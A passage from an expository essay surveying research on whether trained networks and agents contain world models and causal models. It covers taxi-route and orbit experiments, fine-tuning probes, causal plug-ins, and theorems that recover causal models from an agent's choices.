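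Predicting legal next moves is weak evidence that a network has recovered a game's rules. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, any move is legal until its column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using the board as input, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network with perfect next-move predictions has recovered the rules exactly, but this example shows that a network can make nearly perfect predictions and may still have recovered almost none of the rules.

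Their own tests check longer sequences of moves. They rely on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, which implies that for any two different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may be long, so checking single moves can miss the difference. In the taxi data, a state is the current intersection together with the destination. The compression test takes two routes that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two routes that lead to different states, finds continuations that are legal after only one of them, and checks whether the network allows those continuations after that route and not the other.

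| Training routes | Same state treated alike | Separating continuations found | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 5% | 24% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 100% | 74% |

The distinction test is a slightly unfair measure of the network trained on shortest routes. It counts a turn as allowed only if the network gives it a probability above 1%, but a network that has learned to take the shortest route should give many legal turns a lower probability than that. Training on shortest routes doesn't explain the network's result on the compression test, however. The shortest way to a destination doesn't depend on how the driver reached the current intersection, but the network's predictions did in nine cases out of ten.

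Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by 6,400 of a network's routes. Their procedure starts from the real intersections, uses real streets wherever it can, and adds a false street only when a route requires one. The resulting map has streets labelled north-west that run east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. As a control, they introduced random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so random errors in following a correct map can't alone explain the network's mistakes.

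The detour experiments sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, which is an intervention on the turn. Replacing one turn in a hundred reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69% for the network trained on shortest routes. Its training data had no examples of what to do after a wrong turn, unlike random walks, which include many wrong turns.

The well-known picture of the impossible map comes from the random-walk network, which handled detours best. People often assume that the picture shows a network whose performance collapsed under detours. The other networks' maps were also incoherent, but an incoherent map evidently doesn't always make a network fragile.

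Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that some of the incoherence goes away with more training. They trained a standard transformer on the random walks for six passes instead of one, and it passed the compression test 65% of the time. With 75% detours, 85% of its routes were valid. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones because they used different pairs of endpoints. Ordinary training doesn't reward a transformer for keeping a compact summary of where it is, because it can look up any earlier turn. They then added a second training goal, predicting the network's own next internal state from its current state and the next turn. The two figures rose to 71% and 95%, and the errors left in the reconstructed map were sparse and mostly local.

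Teoh and colleagues also prove that a network that meets both goals perfectly has a belief state, a summary of everything in the past that helps predict the future. But a state recording the entire route would also qualify, so the proof doesn't guarantee that two routes to the same corner produce the same state. With another training method in their comparison, the network passed the compression test only 32% of the time but still produced valid routes under detours 87% of the time. So the compression test measures how unified a network's map is, but it only loosely measures how well the network performs when someone interferes.

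### Orbits without Newton

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton explained those shapes by a force, and the same law applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to see whether it would learn a model like Kepler's or one like Newton's. The transformer predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect, but either kind of model could make predictions that accurate.

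Their inductive bias probe tests how the network learns something new. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way rather than another. Someone who had learned Newtonian mechanics, for example, should generalise in terms of masses, positions and velocities.

1. Choose a world model to test for and define its state. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
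2. Create 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples, in which the correct output depends only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each task, which means continuing its training on those examples.
4. Collect every copy's outputs for the same set of new inputs.
5. Compare the inputs in pairs. If the network generalises by state, two inputs in similar states should get similar outputs on task after task, and two inputs in different states usually should not.
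6. Repeat the comparison with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state directly.

The probe measures whether the network generalises in ways that the world model permits. It doesn't mark individual outputs as right or wrong, because 100 examples leave many reasonable ways to generalise. The orbit network's generalisations were mostly inconsistent with the world model. It gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in very similar states.

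Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. For each of five samples of solar systems, they searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions, and they found a different formula each time. One depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, and not on distance. The same search on the oracle's predictions found Newton's law all five times.

A network trained to predict the next move seems to first learn the differences between states that affect that move, and may learn other differences only partly. In one simple test, a walker moves along a line with five positions. It can't move left from the left end or right from the right end, but every move is legal from the three positions in between. Networks trained on these walks confused positions with the same legal moves more often than positions with different ones, and Othello-playing networks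 did the same with boards.

The probe's scores do not directly measure what training achieved. After training on Othello games, a transformer learned to tell which player had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a transformer with no prior training. Yet the two scored about the same on the probe for treating identical boards alike, and the untrained model scored higher for telling different boards apart.

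### What fine-tuning erases

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the probe found no physics because it changes the network it examines. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged, training only a linear probe to read the force from its activity. On 50 sets of orbits unlike the training data, the readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe given only the raw positions reached 0.45, so much of the accuracy came from the network's computation.

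They also looked for the cause. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, although the original training data covered a wide range of masses. Fine-tuning on this narrow sample made speed and distance harder to read from the network's deeper layers, but mass stayed as easy to read as before.

Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction, by making the original network seem to have learned more than it had. Networks trained on simulated supernovae predicted them badly, and a linear probe's estimates of the energy were off by about 140% on average. Fine-tuning cut the error to 18%, but the networks acquired the knowledge behind this improvement during fine-tuning.

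This is a good reason to distrust fine-tuning as a way to find out what a network already contains, but it is weaker evidence that the orbit network had learned Newton's law. A linear probe can read information that the network never uses. The task also requires computing something close to force, because over a short interval, a planet's acceleration is roughly the difference between its next step and its last one. A network that has computed the next position has therefore nearly computed the force per unit of mass. The formula that Internò and colleagues recovered from their readings contained the right 1/r² term, plus a term that doesn't belong there. Even if the network contained Newton's law, it didn't use the law to learn the new tasks it was given.

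### One architecture, two models of the solar system

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) think the original network had trouble representing space, a more basic task than calculating forces. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, whose internal codes were random at the start of training. The codes for neighbouring points were therefore initially no more alike than those for distant points. Even after training on 20 billion symbols, the codes for the points on a circular orbit formed four blurry clouds. A network that represents space this poorly can hardly calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

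They replaced the symbols with ordinary numbers and added noise to the training data so that the network learned to recover from small errors. Then they varied how many past positions the network received as input. With 100, a linear probe could decode the dimensions of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probe could decode the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The same architecture had learned something like Kepler's model with 100 positions and something like Newton's with two.

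The network with the longer context had the less causal model but predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. The result also shows that a network can predict well without the force being easy to read from it.

Kepler's model correctly describes the simulated planets' orbits as ellipses, but it would go wrong if something intervened, such as a comet hitting a planet and changing its velocity. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix points from two different orbits until all 100 came from after the collision, while a network that calculates the force would need only two positions from after the collision. Liu and colleagues speculate that this is why a mechanistic model should do better in unfamiliar situations.

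Even the Newtonian network could have learned only part of Newton's law. Every orbit in the data went around the same sun, so the network could learn how the force depends on position but not how it depends on the sun's mass.

### When one factor changes alone

Large simulators learn from video or from an agent's interactions, usually without a known law to check them against. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) count OpenAI's Sora, Google DeepMind's Genie, Nvidia's Cosmos and Meta's V-JEPA 2 among the milestones, and mention a debate over whether video generators like Sora are world models. A generated video can look right even if the model's internal state combines factors that are separate in the world.

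For example, suppose that every block in the training videos is solid and made of the same material, so that its mass m in kilograms always equals its volume s in litres. A push of force F gives the block an acceleration of F/m. Now suppose the network's state contains a single number,

z = αs + (1 − α)m,

and the network predicts an acceleration of F/z. Since s and m are always equal in the videos, z equals both of them and every prediction is correct, whatever α is. But a hollow block with a volume of 2 and a mass of 1 accelerates at F, and a network with α = 1 predicts F/2. Training might well favour α = 1, because volume is visible in a single frame, while mass has to be inferred from how the block moves. More videos of solid blocks would not help.

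To catch this kind of error, a tester has to change one factor, leave the others alone, and know what would really have happened. Real footage can't show that, but a tester can reset a physics simulator to the same moment and run it again with that factor changed. The attempts to fix the error therefore rely on simulated scenes.

Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, insert a causal layer between the part of a simulator that encodes an image and the part that predicts the next state. The layer learns a matrix A, whose entries are the strengths of the arrows between factors, and a penalty pushes A towards a graph without loops:

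tr(exp(A ∘ A)) − d

Here A ∘ A squares each entry of A, and d is the number of factors. The diagonal of the exponential adds up the paths that lead from a factor back to itself, so the penalty is zero only if no such paths exist. Training has three stages. The ordinary simulator learns to predict, then the causal layer learns while the rest stays fixed, and finally the predictor adjusts to the new layer. During the second stage, the layer also learns to match the simulator's true state, such as the objects' positions and velocities.

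In the test, Ding and colleagues change one variable in a scene, rerun the physics, and check whether the model's prediction is closer to the true result than to any other candidate. They added the layer to eight models. In a scene with three bodies attracting one another, the best-known case improved from 11% correct to 41%. The headline average gain of 102.5% is the mean of the eight relative gains. The mean score rose from about 12% to 24%.

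In the case that started at 11%, the average of one divided by the true result's rank was already 0.535, so the true result usually came second. The candidates included futures without the intervention, so the model may often have picked one of those instead.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from parts of the training procedure other than the causal layer. When Ding and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on one of the models, the full version scored 31%, the version without the causal layer scored 28%, and the original model scored 11.5%. The results also varied between settings. On a chemistry benchmark, one model's score on interventions fell from 53% to 36%, and another's accuracy at ordinary one-step prediction fell from 99.5% to 16%. The method also uses labels for the true state, which a robot watching the world would not have. These labels identify exactly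 the factors that the block network mixed up.

The model in *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) builds a new causal graph for each action instead of using a fixed one, because a robot arm's action determines which objects touch. Suppose the arm pushes a red block, which slides into a blue one. From what happened, the model infers the blocks' hidden properties, such as mass and friction, and the noise in that event. To predict what would have happened if the arm had grasped the red block, it keeps these inferred values but replaces the graph, which may no longer have an arrow from the red block to the blue one. This procedure follows Pearl's steps of abduction, action and prediction, except that the graph depends on the action.

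A robot's log can show the average effect of each action if the robot sometimes tried the alternatives and the log contains everything that influenced the choice of action. Yang and colleagues show that even such a log doesn't reveal what a different action would have done in a particular case, just as a trial can't distinguish the inert drug from the one that reverses outcomes. If pushing and grasping each succeed half the time, the log doesn't show how often switching from one to the other would turn a success into a failure.

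Their planner rejects a change of plan that is too likely to make things worse, so it needs that probability, which the log doesn't determine. It estimates the probability by assuming that the hidden physics and noise would have been the same for both actions, and by using its learned model of how they affect each outcome. In a simulator, Yang and colleagues can check the estimate by running both actions from the same starting point. They can't do this with a real arm, where the estimate is only as accurate as the planner's assumptions.

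### No causal model, a wrong one or a narrow one

On the functional account, a network's causal content depends on which conclusions about interventions the network supports. A network with a wrong causal model and a network with none will both make false predictions, but the false predictions of a wrong model are consistent with one another. A driver with an old map that shows a demolished bridge will head for the bridge from anywhere in town. The taxi network trained on shortest routes, by contrast, makes predictions at an intersection that depend on how the route got there, so no single map fits them, not even a false one. The network reliably gives ordinary directions, but on the functional account it should count as having no causal model of the city as a whole.

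The block network with α = 1 has a wrong causal model. In its model, a block's resistance to a push depends on its volume, so the network will underestimate the acceleration of every hollow block in the same way. The Newtonian network of Liu and colleagues is the best candidate for a correct but narrow model, because it seems to represent correctly how force depends on position, though only for one particular sun.

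It is harder to distinguish a wrong model from a narrow one. The block network is right about every solid block, so one could call it a correct model of solid blocks. The functional account seems to rule this out, because it counts every conclusion a model supports, even those nobody has reason to draw, and a network produces some output for any input. By that standard, Newton's mechanics can't count as simply a correct model of slow particles, because it also supports wrong conclusions about fast ones. Healey's view, on which a claim has content only where the inferences around it are reliable, has the opposite problem. The block network's inferences about hollow blocks are never reliable, so on this view it could never be wrong about them.

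A defender's best answer is probably that a network's use determines the scope of its model, just as use determined the content of the hospital network's 0.74. In a warehouse that handles only solid blocks, the block network has a correct model of narrow scope. If the warehouse starts to rely on it for hollow blocks, the same internal state becomes a mistake about them. A drawback of this view is that a network can acquire a false belief because its owner changed the stock. But an engineer would describe the problem the same way, and the view explains why accuracy on the old stock could not have revealed it.

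## Does competent action require a causal model?

The block network in the warehouse could treat volume as mass because it never had to push a hollow block. If its job had included blocks of every material, its false model would have led to bad pushes. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems that come close to showing that any system which acts well in enough different circumstances must have the right causal model. One theorem is about agents that cope with changes to their environment, and the other is about agents that pursue many goals. Both show that an observer can work out a model of the environment from the agent's choices alone, but they leave open whether the agent itself represents that model.

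### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, and readers often take the title as a fair statement of the result. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that the theorem is much weaker. It shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, so it always does the same thing in the same state. Conant and Ashby count that function as the model. But a constant function is also deterministic, so by this standard a controller that does the same thing whatever happens could be a model of the system it controls.

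Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates what such a controller lacks with a thermostat that someone has rewired to run an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. It regulates the temperature well only while the mechanisms around it stay the same, so its success is not evidence that it contains information about them. If an agent kept succeeding after every such rewiring, its success would be much harder to explain without mentioning a model.

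### Low regret under every intervention

Richens and Everitt prove a formal version of that idea. In their setting, an agent makes one decision, perhaps after observing something, and receives a score that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. They model the environment as a causal graph, with a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. The agent's regret is the gap between its expected score and the best expected score available.

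In the hospital example, the decision is whether to prescribe the drug, and the score is the patient's chance of survival, which depends on the drug and on whether the patient is resistant. With the numbers in the example, treatment is better only if the patient is more likely than not to be resistant. Since only resistant patients have hypertension, the best policy is to treat exactly the patients who have it. About 47% of all patients survive under this policy.

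A doctor could follow this rule without any opinion about why hypertension and resistance go together. But suppose a new diet gives everybody hypertension. The rule would lead the doctor to treat everybody, and more people would die than if the doctor treated nobody. If hypertension had *caused* resistance, the diet would have made everybody resistant and treating everybody would have been right. So a doctor who hears about the diet and still prescribes well must somehow have taken account of the direction of causation.

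The theorem requires low regret after every *local* intervention. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores all other variables, such as setting it to a constant, adding 1 to it, or swapping yes and no. The experimenter can also choose at random between several local interventions, with any probabilities, and can hide observations from the agent. Richens and Everitt exclude interventions such as "make Y depend on X" because these create a loop if Y already causes X, so the experimenter would need to know part of the graph to set the test.

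If an agent has zero regret in all these cases, its choices determine the whole causal graph over the variables that affect the score, and all the probabilities. If its regret never exceeds a small δ, its choices determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to δ. The approximate graph has no false arrows, but it may lack arrows for weak effects. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with an approximately correct causal model can calculate a low-regret policy for any score that depends on the modelled variables.

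Surprisingly, an observer who watches only one variable, the agent's decision, can recover relations among variables that the agent itself may never see, such as resistance.

The theorem rests on several assumptions. The agent knows which intervention has taken place, as the doctor knows about the diet. This makes the result more general, because an agent needs to know at least as much to cope with unannounced changes as with announced ones. No single decision can be best in every possible environment, since an agent could then succeed without knowing anything. The observer must have a list of the relevant variables that includes every common cause. The theorem also holds only for almost all parameter values, in the same sense as the causal hierarchy theorem. The exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as one in which X affects only how widely Y varies while the expected score depends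 only on Y's average. The agent's choices would then not depend on X.

Two further assumptions limit the result more. One is that the decision doesn't affect any of the environment variables that the score depends on. This holds for most classifiers, since labelling an X-ray doesn't change the patient's bones, but not for a robot. Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to hold without this assumption, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending it in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

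The other is that the observer already knows how the score depends on the decision and the environment. In the hospital, the observer must know what the drug does to resistant and non-resistant patients, and can then use the doctor's choices to work out how resistance and hypertension are connected. So this theorem doesn't help determine whether the network had the drug's effect right, which was the question raised by its score of 0.74.

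### Recovering the model from the agent's choices

The proof repeats one trick many times. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing Y, which is either 0 or 1. The experimenter announces that with probability q they will force Y to 0, and that otherwise they will leave it alone. If p is the probability that Y = 1 when nobody interferes, then the probability that Y = 1 in this game is (1 − q)p, and the agent should guess 1 as long as this is above one half. The experimenter raises q from 0 and waits for the agent to stop guessing 1. If it stops at q = 0.375, then

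(1 − 0.375) × p = 0.5, so p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

The agent never stated a probability, but its change of guess reveals one. (If it guesses 0 from the start, the experimenter forces Y to 1 instead and does the same calculation.)

To find out whether X affects Y, the experimenter repeats the game with X fixed first at 1 and then at 0. Suppose the agent again stops guessing 1 at q = 0.375 when X is 1, but stops at q = 1/6 when X is 0. Then P(Y = 1 ∣ do(X = 1)) is 0.8 and P(Y = 1 ∣ do(X = 0)) is 0.5/(5/6) = 0.6, so X affects Y. If the agent had stopped at the same point both times, X would have no effect on Y. In a larger graph, the experimenter fixes every variable except Y and changes one of them at a time, which separates direct causes from indirect ones.

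Detecting an arrow from Y to X requires a different game, in which the agent sees X before guessing Y. If the agent never sees X, the arrow doesn't affect its score, so the experimenter can't detect the arrow from its choices. In the new game, the experimenter sets Y to 1 and leaves X alone with probability q, and otherwise sets Y to 0 and X to 1. An agent that sees X = 1 should guess that Y = 1 if q × r is greater than 1 − q, where r is P(X = 1 ∣ do(Y = 1)). If it switches at q = 2/3, then r = 0.5. The experimenter measures P(X = 1 ∣ do(Y = 0)) in the same way, and a difference between the two probabilities shows that Y affects X.

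These inferences depend on knowing what the agent wants. If the agent valued a correct guess of 1 twice as much as a correct guess of 0, the same switch at 0.375 would imply that p is about 0.53 instead of 0.8. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, behaviour isn't enough to recover both the goal and the model, since many pairs of goal and model lead to the same choices. Levine also lists as an open problem how many observations the method would need if each showed only one sampled action.

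Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with one yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. For example, the variables could be two diseases that a doctor can cure but not observe, and the decision could be whether to give pain relief. When the regret bound was 30% of the difference in expected score between the two decisions, the method still found the right direction of causation about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

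This result is encouraging about the method, but it isn't evidence about trained agents, because the experiment didn't use any. The program worked out the best decision from the true environment and chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the allowed regret. The method therefore recovered a causal model that the programmers had used to produce the choices.

The theorem applies however the agent learned. If a learning algorithm reliably produces low-regret policies for all these interventions, its training data and built-in assumptions must together determine the causal model. Richens and Everitt therefore describe learning to adapt to new conditions as containing a hidden causal discovery problem. The hierarchy theorem implies that the hospital's records alone almost never determine the model, so no amount of training on them alone could guarantee a network that prescribes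 well after every change to the hospital.

### Agents that pursue many goals

Rodney Brooks gave up on internal models because he thought a robot could look at the world instead, since the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues argue in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that this can't work for a sufficiently general agent. In their setting, the environment stays the same and the goals change. The agent's actions now affect the environment, and the observer doesn't have to know their effects in advance.

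The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Each action leads from one state to the next with fixed probabilities, and the agent can reach any state from any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is likely to go wrong, the robot should look for the engineer. The observer wants to recover the agent's world model, which is a table of transition probabilities that gives the probability of every next state for each state and action.

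Suppose an observer wants to know the probability P that a robot gets through a certain door when it pushes. The observer gives the robot this goal: either flash a green light now and get through on *at most* k of its next 100 pushes, or flash a red light now and get through on *more than* k. After the flash, the robot can do nothing to improve its chances except keep returning to the door to push, so it needs to pick the right colour, which for a given k depends on P. For k = 0 it should almost certainly pick red, and for k = 100 it has to pick green. If P is 0.7, a perfect robot switches to green when k reaches 70. The observer can therefore find P to within about 0.01 by repeating the test with different values of k and seeing where the light changes from red to green.

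For imperfect agents, the theorem gives a bound. Let δ be the failure rate, defined so that the agent achieves each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Let n be the depth of the goals, which is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence. The error in the recovered probability P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, this is about 0.07 for an optimal agent and 0.1 for one with a failure rate of 0.5. At a failure rate of 0.9 it is 0.22, but it falls to 0.02 if the depth rises to 10,001. So an agent that does badly at very long tasks can still reveal an accurate model, as long as its success rate stays a fixed fraction of the best agent's.

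The bound is less useful for rare events. For P = 0.01 and n = 101, the error can be as large as 0.014 even if the agent never fails, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues also conclude that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, may never have to learn about unlikely transitions. Some of the events people most want an agent to foresee are rare.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state, so the possible outcomes had a probability of at least 0.2 on average. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 randomly chosen actions. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

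| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals hardly helped with the least experienced agents, presumably because the method can't recover better information than the agent has. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing for these agents, but the method still worked because they did well on average. Nayebi (2026) has since proved in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that low average regret is enough to bound the average error.

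The experiment has the same weakness as the one with 1,000 environments. The agents were model-based, meaning that each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to plan. The extraction program had access only to the agents' choices, so it did recover information it had not been given, but the agents were already known to have a model. A test of the claim against Brooks would need agents trained without an explicit model.

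### What the choices leave undetermined

An agent whose goals all end after one step needs no world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can infer any bound on the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if they are perfect. For example, an agent choosing between two treatments to get a patient through the night only has to know which one gives the better chance of survival, and the same treatment could be better whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 9% and 8%.

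"No world model" slightly overstates this. If the agent optimally chooses one action over another to bring about an outcome, the chosen action makes that outcome at least as likely as the other would. This is qualitative information about the effects of interventions. On the functional account, an agent that reliably withheld the harmful drug from patients who weren't resistant would have some causal content, even if nobody could infer a survival rate from its behaviour.

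The guessing game also involved a single decision, but it revealed a probability because the experimenter controlled and announced q, and so could compare the unknown probability with a known one. The number k serves the same purpose in the door example, but a one-step goal includes no known value for comparison.

Even an agent's success at long goals doesn't determine all of the causal structure in its environment. Suppose the state consists of two lamps, X and Y, and that after every action they are either both on or both off. X might switch Y on within the same time step, or Y might switch X on. The transition probabilities are the same either way, and an agent can use them to plan perfectly for any goal, so even perfect choices don't reveal which lamp controls the other. If one of the agent's actions operated X alone, the probabilities would show whether Y followed. Without such an action,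 the causal direction matters only when somebody else interferes with a lamp. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to changed environments than to pursue new goals in the same one.

Nayebi also proves that even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities doesn't in general determine counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently. The exception is an environment without chance, where each action has only one possible result. So an agent could satisfy the conditions of either theorem in a world with the inert drug or the outcome-reversing drug, and its choices would not show which of the two it was prescribing. Nayebi adds that the recovered probabilities can be read causally only if the agent's choosing an action amounts to an intervention on that action.

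### Randomised agents and hidden states

The original theorem about goals applies only to agents that always make the same choice in the same situation and see the full state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. If the agent chooses at random, the failure rate must be below one half. Otherwise, the robot at the door could choose between green and red by tossing a coin. It would succeed at least half as often as the best possible robot, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

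Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough, at least for agents that don't randomise. The observer can offer a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures, instead of asking for at most 70 successes in any order. Suppose a perfect robot would rather bet on three failed pushes in a row than on one success, but would rather bet on one success than on four failures in a row. Then P must be smaller than (1 − P)³ and larger than (1 − P)⁴, which puts it between about 0.28 and 0.32. The error also shrinks faster as these goals get longer.

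The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. By this theorem, even a robot that sees nothing must have information about the door if it does well at the goals. Cifuentes admits that this is counterintuitive and attributes it to how the goals are defined. They refer to the real state of the world, not to what the robot sees, and they have no deadline. After flashing its light, a blind robot can wander at random, because it will eventually have pushed at the door 100 times. It can achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has. The only skill it needs is choosing the colour, which takes knowledge of one probability and some arithmetic. If the goals referred only to the robot's observations, a blind robot could be optimal while knowing nothing, and Cifuentes suspects that adding a penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

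Nayebi avoids this oddity by asking agents to bet on their future observations. In a fair bet, the agent says whether some observation will follow a given series of actions. Even perfect answers to every such bet don't reveal how likely the observations are, since the agent should say yes whether the probability is 60% or 90%. But if the agent chooses between betting on the observation and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, its choices across a range of lotteries reveal the probability, as they did when the experimenter varied q.

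Nayebi's most useful result here is about memory. A robot might face two corridors that look identical, but turning left leads to the charger 90% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other. A robot that remembers nothing about how it got there has to bet the same way in both. If it always bets that left leads to the charger, it does perfectly in one corridor and wins only a ninth as often as it could in the other, for an average regret of 0.44. A robot with lower average regret must be in different internal states in the two corridors. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers the related case in which the agent's input no longer contains a label for the environment, so whatever the agent knows about how its environment has changed must come from its own history and be in its memory.

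### Encoding a model and using one

Richens and Everitt say that a low-regret policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. Someone with the whole policy could calculate anything about interventions that they could calculate from the model. From this they conclude that the agent "must have learned" the model, and the titles of both papers make similar claims. This conclusion goes further than the equivalence, because something can determine a fact without representing it. A table of sunrise and sunset times for a town at a known latitude determines the tilt of the Earth's axis, but nothing in the table represents the tilt, and a farmer could use the table without knowing about the tilt. In the guessing game, the experimenter divides 0.5 by 0.625, while the agent only has to change its guess at the right moment.

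A lookup table could do that if somebody worked out the best decision for each intervention on a very fine grid and stored the answers in a machine like the grill controller with 800 rows. Both theorems apply to such a machine as they do to any other agent, because their assumptions concern only what the agent chooses.

The functionalists' reply to Block, that such a table would be impossibly large, works here too. A real agent that succeeded after every local intervention in a large environment would have to compute its answers, and a causal model is the most obvious thing to compute them from. This is a good argument about such an agent, but it relies on the limits of physical memory, not on the theorem. Nobody has tested a trained network on anything like that range of interventions, and a network that succeeds on a few hundred might be using a separate rule of thumb for each.

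In their discussion of limitations, Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. They make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. Levine likewise reads the earlier theorem as leaving open whether or how the agent represents the model internally.

Richens and colleagues also distinguish their aim from that of older results in decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's, which assign beliefs and desires to anyone whose preferences are consistent enough. Some set of beliefs and desires may fit even an agent that acts purely at random, but that wouldn't show that the agent had learned anything. They avoid this problem by assuming that the agent succeeds in the real environment. An agent with a badly false model of that environment would have failed, so the model they recover is approximately true of how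 the environment works.

This is a drawback for the philosophical question, because a theory of content has to allow for error, and an agent with a seriously mistaken model falls outside the theorems. Richens and colleagues describe a variant for such agents, which assumes that an agent's choices are nearly optimal according to *its own* model. The same procedure then recovers that model, true or false. Applied to a robot that planned with the block network's predictions, it should recover a model in which large hollow blocks are hard to push. But this variant can't show that the robot has a model, because it assumes the robot has one.

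An agent can also have a model that its choices don't reveal. Richens and colleagues describe an agent that has learned how its environment works but plans badly. It would fail at many goals, and the procedure might recover little, even though a probe of its internal activity could find the information. So whether a policy encodes a model doesn't establish whether the agent represents it.

The variables in a recovered causal graph may not be ones the system itself uses. In the theorem about interventions, the observer starts with a list of variables and intervenes on those, so the recovered graph has to be about them. Levine asks whether two models that make identical predictions must have variables that translate into each other, or whether an alien mind might divide the world up quite differently. A network that prescribed perfectly might have no single state for resistance, even if an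 observer could use its choices to draw a graph that includes resistance.

How much this matters depends on what one thinks representation is. A defender of the functional account can take the theorem about interventions as proof of part of their view. Given the score and the list of variables, only one causal graph is compatible with a complete description of what an optimal agent would choose under every intervention. The defender may add that the distinction between encoding a model and using it matters little, since an agent that always chooses the action that is best according to the model is using it fully. This reply works better for the ideal agent than for a real one, which meets only some interventions and whose choices may fit several graphs.

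On Shea's view, a system would need internal states that are related to one another as the causes are, and further processing that depends on those relations. Neither of the Richens theorems establishes this. Nayebi's result about memory comes somewhat closer, because it shows that the robot's internal state must differ between the two corridors and that its choices depend on this difference. But a single difference could detect one corridor, as the bending strip in a thermostat detects temperature, without being part of anything like a map of the building.

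## When does an action count as an intervention?

Nayebi's condition that choosing an action must amount to an intervention on it also matters outside the theorems. On the functional account, a causal model gets much of its content from the actions it guides. But do(X = x) is an operation on equations, and the equations don't determine which real action it corresponds to. For a doctor, do(drug = 1) could mean writing a prescription, handing over a pill or watching the patient swallow it. Until that is settled, the model makes no prediction about what will happen in the hospital.

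*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows that the most natural way to connect actions to interventions makes causal models impossible to refute.

### A test that no model can fail

In their example, Omar has measured two quantities, A and B. Both average 0, the variance is 1 for A and 2 for B, and their covariance is 1. Omar is sure there is no hidden common cause, but doesn't know which quantity causes the other. Sofia is sure that A causes B. In her model, B is A plus independent noise, so if Omar sets B to 5, A should keep its average of 0 and its variance of 1. In the opposite model, A is half of B plus independent noise, so setting B to 5 should move A's average to 2.5.

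Omar tries something, and B has an average of 0 and a variance of 7. Sofia points out that he hasn't set B to 5. After his second attempt, B is always 5, but A is always 1. Sofia says he must have intervened on A as well and asks him to change only B. After his third attempt, B is always 5 and A has its usual distribution, and Sofia says she was right.

Her reply to the second attempt would be reasonable if she had seen Omar tamper with A, but her only evidence is that A changed. Someone who thought that B causes A could use the same reasoning to reject the third attempt. They would say that because A's average didn't move to 2.5, Omar must have interfered with A to keep it where it was.

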